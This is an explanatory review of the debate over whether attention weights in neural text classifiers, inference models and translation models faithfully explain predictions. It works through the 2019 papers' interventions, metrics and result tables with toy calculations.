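# Is attention interpretable? Evidence from text classification, inference and translation tasks

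## What is attention, and what would make it an explanation?

Attention is a component of a neural network that combines a sequence of vectors into one by taking their weighted average. In language processing, each vector stands for a word or a piece of a word, and the network computes new weights for every input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the mechanism because earlier neural translation systems encoded each source sentence as a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Attention soon spread to nearly every kind of neural model for text.

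The attention weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so they are easy to draw as a heatmap over the input words, called an attention map. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) show one for a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier gave the review a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the map highlights the word "waste". They remark that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for the score.

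That conclusion is a causal claim, and the heatmap alone does not establish it. The heatmap shows the weights in an average computed partway through the network, but not whether different weights would have changed the verdict. Still, researchers have read the weights causally from early on. Bahdanau and colleagues described a weight as reflecting the importance of a source position, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, wrote that attention provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to a classification decision. The habit has lasted. *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, describes attention weights as the most common way to see where a transformer looks, but adds that nothing directly ties the weight on a position to the final answer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token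 Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says the weights' value as evidence is still contested.

### From words to weights

In the models of the original debate, attention usually operates on the output of an encoder, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. Bahdanau and colleagues used two such networks, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their states at each word i into a hidden state hᵢ. In "what a waste of time", the hidden state at "waste" therefore also contains information from the words before and after it. An attention weight on that position applies to all of this information, even though a heatmap colours only the one word.

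Next, a small scoring network compares each hidden state with another vector, the query q, and returns one number:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

The network learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v during training. The function tanh squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1. Because the formula adds the two terms together, this version goes by the name of additive attention. A common alternative, scaled dot-product attention, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the two forms as theoretically similar. (Transformers use the dot-product form for self-attention, in which every position of a sequence takes its turn as the query.)

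A softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The context vector is the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

An output layer maps c to a prediction. With two classes it can be as simple as ŷ = σ(θ·c), where θ is a learned vector and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues' paper uses "context vector" to mean the query rather than c.

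In an invented example, the encoder reads "waste of time" and returns the hidden states (3, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the words' scores are 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The first entry of the context vector is 0.67 × 3 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.24 × 1, or about 2.33, and the second is about 0.58. If the output layer's learned weights are θ = (−1.5, 0.5), then θ·c is about −3.2, and applying σ gives a 4% probability that the phrase is positive. An attention map would show "waste" as dark, "time" as paler and "of" as almost white.

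Two ingredients went into that 0.04: the weights, and the hidden states they multiply. Only the weights appear on the map.

### Where the query comes from

The formulas do not specify what q is. Both q and the meaning of a high weight vary with the type of task.

In a single-sequence task, such as judging a review, there is no second text to compare the words with. Yang and colleagues therefore compare them with a single vector that is the same for every review. The vector starts out random, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. They describe it as a fixed query, "what is the informative word". Their system applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document, with a separate learned query at each level.

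In pair-sequence tasks, the query comes from the second text. In natural language inference, for example, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) score the premise words against the network's last hidden state after it has read both sentences. In one of their examples, the two sentences disagree about whether something is blue or pink. The model puts weight on "pink", the colour of a coat in the premise, but not on "yellow", the colour of a toy. They picked their examples by hand from ten random samples, so this one doesn't show how often attention maps look like this. A second version of their model computes new weights for each word of the hypothesis.

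Question answering works the same way. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, built questions from news summaries by blanking out a name, as in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson", and trained a model to find the missing name in the article. Their query is an encoding of the question. They interpret the weights as how much the network attends to each word of the document when answering. A different question about the same article changes the query, so the weights can change too.

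In translation, the query changes within a single input. The decoder, which writes the translation, has a state sₜ₋₁ just before it writes word t, and Bahdanau and colleagues score all the source positions against that state. Each output word gets its own weights and context vector, so the full attention map is a grid with one row per word of the translation. In one of their examples, "the man" becomes "l'homme" in French. The form of the French article depends on the noun that follows, and in the row for "l'" the model spreads its weight over both "the" and "man".

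Rocktäschel and colleagues attached an early caveat to their maps. In their model the output layer receives the context vector and, by a separate route, the final hidden state itself:

h* = tanh(Wₚc + Wₓh_N)

Here h_N is the same final state that served as the query. They wrote that interpretations based on the attention weights require care, because the model need not rely on the attention-weighted part alone. They published this four years before the debate that follows.

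### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of two things people ask of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either one without the other. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a bad review is highly plausible because a human reader would have picked the same word, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about attention patterns in general, which can match human intuitions about language without describing the mechanism behind the output. It adds that a faithful explanation may look odd, since a model need not solve a problem the way a person does.

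Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a persuasive explanation with one that reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If that explanation is persuasive but wrong, it may be the worst outcome. Testing whether explanations improve users' decisions doesn't show whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though no heatmap had anything to do with how the system decided.

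Human judges therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot measure it either, because a mistaken prediction needs explaining as much as a correct one. The remaining option is to treat the heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and to test that claim on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg extend this to methods considered interpretable by design, among which researchers had counted attention. They say the claim that such methods are interpretable also needs proof.

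A heatmap also assigns one number to each word, as though words contributed separately. Often they don't. Yang and colleagues note that "good" can appear in the harshest reviews as part of "not good". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists attention weights among the methods for scoring individual words and observes that such scores cannot capture words that influence a prediction jointly. Even a good heatmap therefore loses some information. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and propose measuring faithfulness by degrees, since a counterexample can disqualify any method held to a standard of perfection. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or the other way round.

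### Three questions that are easy to merge

"Is attention interpretable?" tends to bundle together three questions that call for different experiments.

Whether a model needs learned attention to perform well is a question about the whole model and a whole dataset. The test compares how two copies of the model score on unseen examples, one trained normally and the other trained with every attention weight fixed at the same value. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, put this test first because, they argue, there is no point in using attention weights to explain anything if the model gains nothing from learning them.

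Whether a prediction depends on its attention weights is a question about one input and one trained model. One can test this by keeping the hidden states fixed, replacing the original weights with different ones, and checking whether the output changes. A model could need attention for the hardest tenth of its inputs and still give the same output on the rest under almost any weights, and its average score would not show this difference.

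Readers of a heatmap usually assume that the weights rank the inputs by importance, so that a darker word mattered more than a paler one. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) takes this ranking to be the explanation that a heatmap implies. This ranking can be wrong even where the prediction depends on the weights. For example, scrambling all the weights may change the prediction even though the word with the second-highest weight matters more than the word with the highest.

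A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the next, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from answering one question and drawing a conclusion about another.

### Interventions and measures

Most of the experiments use one of four interventions. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) defines three of them. Uniform attention gives each of the T positions a weight of 1/T. Random attention draws a number between 0 and 1 for each position and rescales the numbers to sum to 1. Permuted attention shuffles the learned weights across positions, so the map stays as peaked as before but the peaks fall on arbitrary words. The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so Jain and Wallace shuffle each map 100 times and take the median change in the output.

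The remaining intervention, erasure, is more selective. Serrano and Smith set one or more chosen weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and rerun the output layer. Without rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the output might change for that reason alone. Erasure at the attention layer differs from deleting a word from the text because it leaves the hidden states of the neighbouring words unchanged, including any information they contain about the erased word.

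The timing of an intervention matters as much as its type. In what Vashishth and colleagues call "Train+Infer", the altered weights are in place throughout training and testing, so the rest of the network can adapt to them. In "Infer", the weights are altered only at test time, in a model that learned with normal attention. Retraining shows whether a model can do without learned attention, which bears on the first of the three questions. Inference-only alteration shows whether a trained model depends on its attention weights, which bears on the other two. It is also the harsher test, because the output layer may receive context vectors unlike any it received in training. Sun describes this as a general limitation of intervention tests, since part of the measured effect may come from pushing the model outside its familiar range of inputs. Vashishth and colleagues report permuted attention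 only in the inference-only form because their software, TensorFlow, could not train through a shuffle.

To say how far a prediction has moved, Jain and Wallace use total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σₖ |ŷ₁ₖ − ŷ₂ₖ|

In the toy example, the original output is 4% positive and 96% negative. Uniform weights change the context vector to (1.67, 1) and the output to 12% positive and 88% negative. The TVD between the two outputs is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. TVD ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap.

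For the distance between two attention maps the usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each map with the average of the two, ᾱ:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ)

KL(p ‖ r) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). Suppose one map puts all its weight on "waste" and another puts all of it on "time". Their average has ½ on each of the two words, both KL terms equal 1 × ln(1/½) = ln 2, and the JSD is about 0.69. No pair of maps can score higher, however long the text. (Serrano and Smith, and Vashishth and colleagues in one of their tests, apply JSD to predictions as well.)

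The table applies each intervention to "waste of time", with the hidden states and the output layer held fixed.

| Attention | Weights on "waste", "of", "time" | Probability of positive | TVD from original prediction | JSD from original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Random (one draw) | 0.13, 0.60, 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
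| Permuted (one shuffle) | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Erasure of "waste" | 0, 0.27, 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

All five rows lead to the same label, negative. Counting only changed labels would show no effect, whereas TVD shows effects of up to 0.31. Studies that report accuracy and those that report TVD can therefore seem to disagree about the same model.

The attention map also cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction, because attention weights have no sign. Erasing "time" instead of "waste" lowers the probability of positive from 0.04 to 0.02, so "time", with a weight of 0.24, had been pushing slightly towards positive, against the prediction.

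### The papers of 2019

Four papers from 2019 set the terms of the debate. Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and inference. Serrano and Smith studied only text classifiers and deliberately chose a weaker requirement, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the attention layer's inputs, regardless of how the encoder had already changed the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that the answer depends on what "explanation" means and that a fair test must involve the whole model, including its trained parts. They designed four tests for two-class text classification. Because the case against attention rested largely on text classification, Vashishth and colleagues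 also intervened on attention weights in inference, question answering and translation. They proposed that whether attention is interpretable depends on the task.

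## What happens to a text classifier when its attention is flattened, randomised or shuffled?

Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in trained classifiers. They shuffled each input's weights 100 times and recorded the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original prediction.

Seven of their datasets are two-class text classification tasks. In two, the model classifies the sentiment of single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) or whole film reviews (IMDB). In three others, it decides whether a tweet mentions a harmful drug reaction, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), or whether a news article is about business or world affairs (AG News). The last two use hospital discharge summaries. In one, the model decides whether a patient has diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia is chronic or acute.

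With two classes, TVD is the change in the probability of either class, because one rises by as much as the other falls. For the review that contains "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006, so half of the shuffles kept the score, originally 0.01, between 0.004 and 0.016. Shuffling moved the large weights to arbitrary words but barely changed the classifier's prediction.

Some of that stability comes from the probability scale, because σ is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. Raising θ·c by 0.48 from about −4.6 lifts the score only from 0.01 to 0.016, but the same increase would lift a score of 0.5 to 0.62. A confident prediction can therefore look insensitive to attention even when the context vector has moved a fair distance.

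Shuffling barely changes an attention map that was nearly flat to begin with, so Jain and Wallace plotted each input's median change in output against its largest attention weight. If one word in a 179-word review (the IMDB average) has a weight of 0.9, a shuffle moves that weight to a different word 178 times out of 179, which makes a small change in the output informative. They found many inputs with a large top weight and a small median change. For these inputs, a heatmap would highlight a handful of words as the reason for a prediction that hardly depends on where the weight goes.

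Jain and Wallace regard positive diabetes cases as an exception to the general pattern. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot. They conjecture that a few words indicate the disease with high precision, and that the prediction drops when those words get too little weight. This did not happen with the negative class, which makes sense if no particular word establishes that a patient does *not* have diabetes.

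Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, repeated the shuffling test on eight classification datasets. On several of them, shuffling again had little effect on the predictions of ordinary LSTMs, a common type of recurrent encoder. They then trained LSTMs with an added penalty for producing hidden states that point in similar directions. Shuffling changed these models' predictions much more, although their accuracy was close to that of the ordinary models. They scored 88.5% on IMDB and 95.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 89.5% and 95.6% for the ordinary models. The effect of shuffling therefore depends at least partly on the trained network and can't be predicted from the task alone.

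### Training without learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter compared normally trained classifiers with copies retrained under uniform attention. They used six of the seven datasets because some of the tweets were no longer available.

Their measure is the F1 score on the positive class, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds). Differences in F1 are hard to compare across datasets because a classifier that labels every case positive scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positives in the test set. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published class sizes, give this baseline and the share of the model's lead over it that is lost with uniform attention.

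| Dataset | Average length (words) | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Loss | F1 of always answering "positive" | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.777 | 24% |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 0.330 | 16% |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.665 | 10% |
| SST | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.666 | 5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.708 | 3% |
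| AG News | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.667 | 1% |

The two hospital tasks lose the most on both measures. The smaller losses are harder to interpret. When Wiegreffe and Pinter reran the normal model on IMDB and SST, it scored about 0.02 higher than Jain and Wallace had reported. The loss of 0.009 on SST could therefore easily be chance, and even the loss of 0.023 on IMDB isn't much larger than the gap that two attempts at the same model can produce.

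Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention adds little or nothing on three of the tasks. They dropped both news datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case. They argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If shuffling the attention weights has little effect on a classifier that doesn't need attention, that is weak evidence about models that do need it.

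This is a good objection to drawing general conclusions from AG News. It doesn't justify trusting a heatmap drawn over an AG News article, though, and people do draw heatmaps over texts like that. The argument also has a gap, because a model that could have managed without learned attention may still depend on its attention weights once it has learned them, and the retraining test cannot detect this.

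### Retraining against alteration at test time

Vashishth and colleagues ran both versions of the test on the same datasets, so their results show how wide that gap is. They used a model with a single layer of additive attention and Yang and colleagues' hierarchical model of words and sentences. The table gives the accuracy of each normal model in per cent, followed by the change in percentage points under each alteration.

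| Model and alteration | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Additive attention, unaltered** | 83.4 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 66.7 |
| Uniform, retrained | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Uniform, inference-only | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Random, retrained | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Random, inference-only | −0.9 | −6.4 | −0.7 | −6.4 |
| Permuted, inference-only | −1.7 | −5.1 | −0.9 | −7.8 |
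| **Hierarchical attention, unaltered** | 83.2 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 65.8 |
| Uniform, retrained | −1.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Uniform, inference-only | −0.8 | −6.5 | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Random, retrained | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Random, inference-only | −1.0 | −8.2 | −1.8 | −10.2 |
| Permuted, inference-only | −1.8 | −5.1 | −0.7 | −10.7 |

Averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and architecture, uniform attention lowers performance by about 0.5 points when the model is retrained and 3.9 points when the change is made only at test time. Random attention lowers it by 0.9 and 4.5 points respectively, and shuffling lowers it by 4.2. The test-time losses differ sharply by dataset. Performance on SST and AG News never drops by more than 1.8 points under any alteration, while on IMDB and Yelp every test-time change lowers it by between 5.1 and 10.7 points.

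The Yelp models also start from a much lower accuracy than the 95.6% that Mohankumar and colleagues report for classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, presumably because they predict ratings on a finer scale. Adjacent ratings are easy to confuse, so a small shift in the output can change the label.

Random attention is milder than it sounds, because no word in a long text can get a very large weight. For 179 words, random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to about 90, so after rescaling no weight can be much above 1/90, which is twice the uniform weight. In the additive model, the random and uniform results never differ by more than 0.2 points. They differ more in the hierarchical model, probably because it averages over single sentences and short lists of sentences, where random differences cancel out less. Shuffling keeps the original peaks, yet on IMDB it does less damage than flattening.

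One number in the paper needs correcting. Vashishth and colleagues write that retrained uniform attention lowers performance on single-sequence tasks by 0.1% on average, relative to the normal model. Dividing each loss in their table by the corresponding baseline gives a larger figure:

(1.0/83.4 + 0.8/90.7 + 0.1/96.4 + 0.5/66.7 + 1.0/83.2 − 0.2/89.7 − 0.1/96.1 + 0.7/65.8) / 8

The average is (1.20 + 0.88 + 0.10 + 0.75 + 1.20 − 0.22 − 0.10 + 1.06) / 8, or about 0.6%. The correction doesn't affect the paper's main contrast, since its figure for pair-sequence tasks is 49.5%.

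Uniform attention weights reduce performance much more when they are imposed only at test time than when the model is trained with them. Vashishth and colleagues say that a model trained with altered weights becomes more robust to them. In a 179-word review, flattening reduces a weight of 0.67 to 0.0056, so that word's contribution to the context vector shrinks by a factor of 120. An output layer trained on the larger contribution cannot compensate at test time. During retraining, it can learn larger weights, and the encoder can learn hidden states whose plain average is enough to determine the label.

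The retrained figures indicate that models for these four datasets mostly don't need learned attention. Several of the losses are about as large as the variation that Vashishth and colleagues report for the normal models, 0.5 points on SST and 0.6 to 0.7 on IMDB. The inference-only figures, though, show that some predictions of the normally trained models on IMDB and Yelp depend on the weights. Training the hierarchical model on IMDB with uniform attention improved its accuracy by 0.2 points, but flattening the weights of the normally trained version lowered it by 6.5 points, so that version relied on learned weights that the model could have done without. Neither set of figures shows whether the weights rank the words correctly.

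A loss of 5 or 6 points is compatible with the small median changes that Jain and Wallace found for many inputs, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label flips. A 5.1-point loss on IMDB means that at least 5 reviews in every 100 went from right to wrong, while the model's output on the rest may hardly have changed. The median over 100 shuffles also hides any change that fewer than half of them produce, so a borderline review whose label flips on 40 shuffles can still have a tiny median change.

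The inference-only losses may also overstate how much a model depends on its attention weights in normal use. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, although the model learned them together. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adds that changing the input alone might never lead the model to produce the imposed weights, so its response to them is poor evidence about faithfulness. A large loss is therefore weaker evidence that the original weights were informative, but a small change is harder to dismiss because the prediction held even with unnatural weights.

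### Which classifiers need learned attention?

Retraining with uniform attention hurts performance most on tasks with long documents in which a few words decide the label. The hospital tasks fit this description best. Length alone isn't enough to cause a larger drop, since performance falls no more on 20 Newsgroups than on SST, even though the posts are six times as long as SST sentences. This is probably because a post about hockey contains hockey words throughout.

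The hospital notes differ from film reviews in many ways besides length, so a cleaner test would change only the amount of irrelevant text. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) did roughly that in *Why and when should you pool?* They compared learned attention with mean-pooling, which averages the hidden states and is therefore the same as retrained uniform attention. They trained LSTM classifiers on IMDB reviews and on answers from Yahoo, which the model had to sort into ten topics. In a second version, they surrounded each training text with random Wikipedia sentences until two thirds of the words were filler. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

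| Dataset and training examples | Uniform, no filler | Learned, no filler | Uniform, with filler | Learned, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 1,000 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 69.8 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, 10,000 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Yahoo, 1,000 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 |
| Yahoo, 10,000 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 61.5 |

The advantage of learned attention grows with filler in every row. With 1,000 Yahoo examples, it rises from slightly negative to 7.5 points. With 10,000 examples it is 3 points, so much of the advantage comes from learning faster when data are scarce. On Yelp reviews with filler, the advantage was 5.2 points with 1,000 examples and vanished with 10,000 (92.7% for uniform attention and 92.5% for learned attention). Maini and colleagues also trained models on clean IMDB reviews and added filler only at test time. Mean-pooling deteriorated badly, and attention deteriorated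 much less.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, prove that averaging dilutes a rare signal in this way. In their model, a text consists of L vectors of random noise. If the text is positive, R of the vectors, in random places, also contain a fixed signal of strength s. A plain average reduces the signal to sR/L. The noise partly cancels out, but its size in the direction of the signal only falls to about 1/√L. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

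(sR/L) / (1/√L) = sR/√L

If R stays the same while texts get longer, s has to grow faster than √L for the errors to disappear. If it grows more slowly, the classifier ends up no better than one that always gives the more common label. With attention, s only has to stay above √(2 ln L) by some fixed factor. That is roughly the largest value expected among L draws of pure noise, so a signal above it can receive most of the weight. When a text goes from 20 words to 2,000, √L grows tenfold, while √(2 ln L) grows by a factor of only 1.6.

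The setting resembles the diabetes task because positive texts contain something that negative ones lack. However, the proof concerns optimal parameters in the limit of very long texts, and the model has no encoder to pass information between words. A recurrent classifier does have one, and it makes a large difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of their diabetes classifier that processes each word separately. Its F1 score was 0.404 with uniform weights, not far above the 0.330 from always answering "positive", and 0.699 with learned weights. With a recurrent encoder, the classifier reached 0.706 even with uniform attention, so the encoder made up for most of what learned attention would have added.

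Results on a larger medical task are similar but less clear. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) used discharge summaries of about 1,500 words to predict which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes applied to a hospital stay. They gave each code its own learned query because they suspected that the evidence for a code often lies in a short snippet, which could be anywhere in the document. Their model reached an F1 score of 0.539 over all pairs of documents and codes. A similar network with max-pooling, which keeps the highest value of each vector entry across all positions, scored 0.419. When they restricted the task to the 50 most common codes, the advantage disappeared (0.614 with attention, 0.625 with max-pooling). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the two networks also differed in size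 and max-pooling is not a uniform average. Still, it suggests that attention does not always help with long documents when the labels are common.

All these classifiers use the same query, or set of queries, for every text, so the encoder can learn in training to supply what the output layer will need. It cannot do this when the decisive word depends on a query that comes with the input. In a retrieval task of this kind in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), transformers trained with uniform attention had an accuracy of about 55%, close to chance, while those with learned attention reached 100%.

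## Are the words with the most attention the ones a text classifier relies on?

Flattening or shuffling an attention map changes all its weights at once, so it can't show whether the word with the most attention mattered more than the others. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings of the same words. Serrano and Smith erased the items with the most attention and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

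### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. A network receives each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in the position reserved for that word. Jain and Wallace take the derivative of the prediction with respect to that 1 and ignore the derivative's sign. They hold the attention weights fixed to measure the effect of changing a word slightly without changing the attention it receives.

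A word's leave-one-out score is the TVD between the predictions for the full text and for the text with that word deleted.

To compare two rankings, they use Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of words. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same word higher and discordant if they disagree. For n words, *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the formula as

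τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means they match on 70% of pairs, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the τ between attention and gradients was 0.29.

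The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes in each classification dataset. The "separate words" encoder transforms each word on its own, so a hidden state contains no information about the neighbouring words.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, separate words | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
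| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

With a recurrent encoder, attention and gradients agree on roughly 70% of word pairs, except on 20 Newsgroups, where they agree on about 55%. The correlations for question answering are lower than most of these, and those for inference are similar. On the hospital notes, the correlation differs significantly from zero for every document, mainly because even weak agreement is unlikely to arise by chance in a document of 2,000 words.

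Jain and Wallace blame the weak agreement on the recurrent encoder, which mixes information from other words into each hidden state. The chain rule shows how this works. Take the simple output layer ŷ = σ(θ·c) and hold the attention weights fixed. With separate words, the gradient for word t is

∂ŷ/∂xₜ = σ′(θ·c) × αₜ × θ·(∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

The attention weight αₜ is a factor of the gradient, so the two rankings are bound to resemble each other. With a recurrent encoder, word t influences every hidden state s, and the gradient becomes a sum over all of them:

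∂ŷ/∂xₜ = σ′(θ·c) × Σₛ αₛ θ·(∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

A word that gets almost no attention can have a large gradient because it changed the hidden state of a neighbouring word that gets a lot of attention.

### How much do the low correlations prove?

Kendall's τ counts a swap between two irrelevant words as heavily as a swap at the top of the ranking. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One invented method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in reverse order. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, but 15 of the 21 pairs are discordant, so τ is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

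Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower τ, and that attention may agree with the other scores on only the top few words. They argue that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet that correlation is on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out scores. They add that attention agrees much better with leave-one-out scores when the encoder processes each word separately (by about 0.375 on average). This second comparison is less convincing, because attention weights then scale the contribution of every word, including the irrelevant ones, so the rankings can agree at the bottom as well as at the top. The bottom of the ranking could still be mostly noise when the encoder is recurrent.

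They also say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Later results make this caveat more important. Jukić and colleagues trained the same kind of recurrent classifier and compared DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, two established methods for tracing a prediction back to the words. The τ between the two was 0.35 on SST and 0.28 on IMDB, slightly below the figures for attention and gradients in the table. More closely related methods agreed more, with a τ of about 0.7 between Integrated Gradients and a variant of it.

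*Order in the Court* (2021) calls this kind of test "agreement as evaluation". According to Lopardo and colleagues, it concluded that consistency between methods should not count as evidence unless a proper ground truth is available. That seems right for the absolute numbers here, because a τ of 0.37 shows that attention and gradients can't both be ranking the words correctly, but not which is wrong.

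### Erasing one item

Serrano and Smith intervened directly on trained models, so their tests didn't need a separate measure of importance. They used four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews, each with five possible ratings. Their hierarchical models follow Yang and colleagues' design, and they erased items only in the final attention layer, where each item is a whole sentence. Their flat models have one attention layer over all the words. They built each type with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that covers at most two words (or sentences) to either side, and with no encoder, which makes 24 models across the four datasets.

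In the single-weight test, they erase the item with the most attention, i\*, and separately erase another item r, chosen at random. Each erasure changes the output from p to a new distribution q. They measure each change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and take the difference:

ΔJS = JS(p, q without i\*) − JS(p, q without r)

In the "waste of time" example, erasing "waste" gives a divergence of 0.085 and erasing "time" gives 0.002, so ΔJS is 0.083. A negative ΔJS would mean that the random item mattered more than the one with the most attention.

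ΔJS was positive for the vast majority of documents. Nearly all the negative values were close to zero, and most occurred where the top item and the random item had almost the same weight. This suggests that attention weights carry some information about which items matter to the classifier. However, many of the positive values were also close to zero, even where the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4. The top item's effect was clearly larger only at still larger gaps in weight.

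Serrano and Smith then counted how often each erasure changed the predicted label. These are the percentages for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Both erasures change the label | Only the top item does | Only the random item does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
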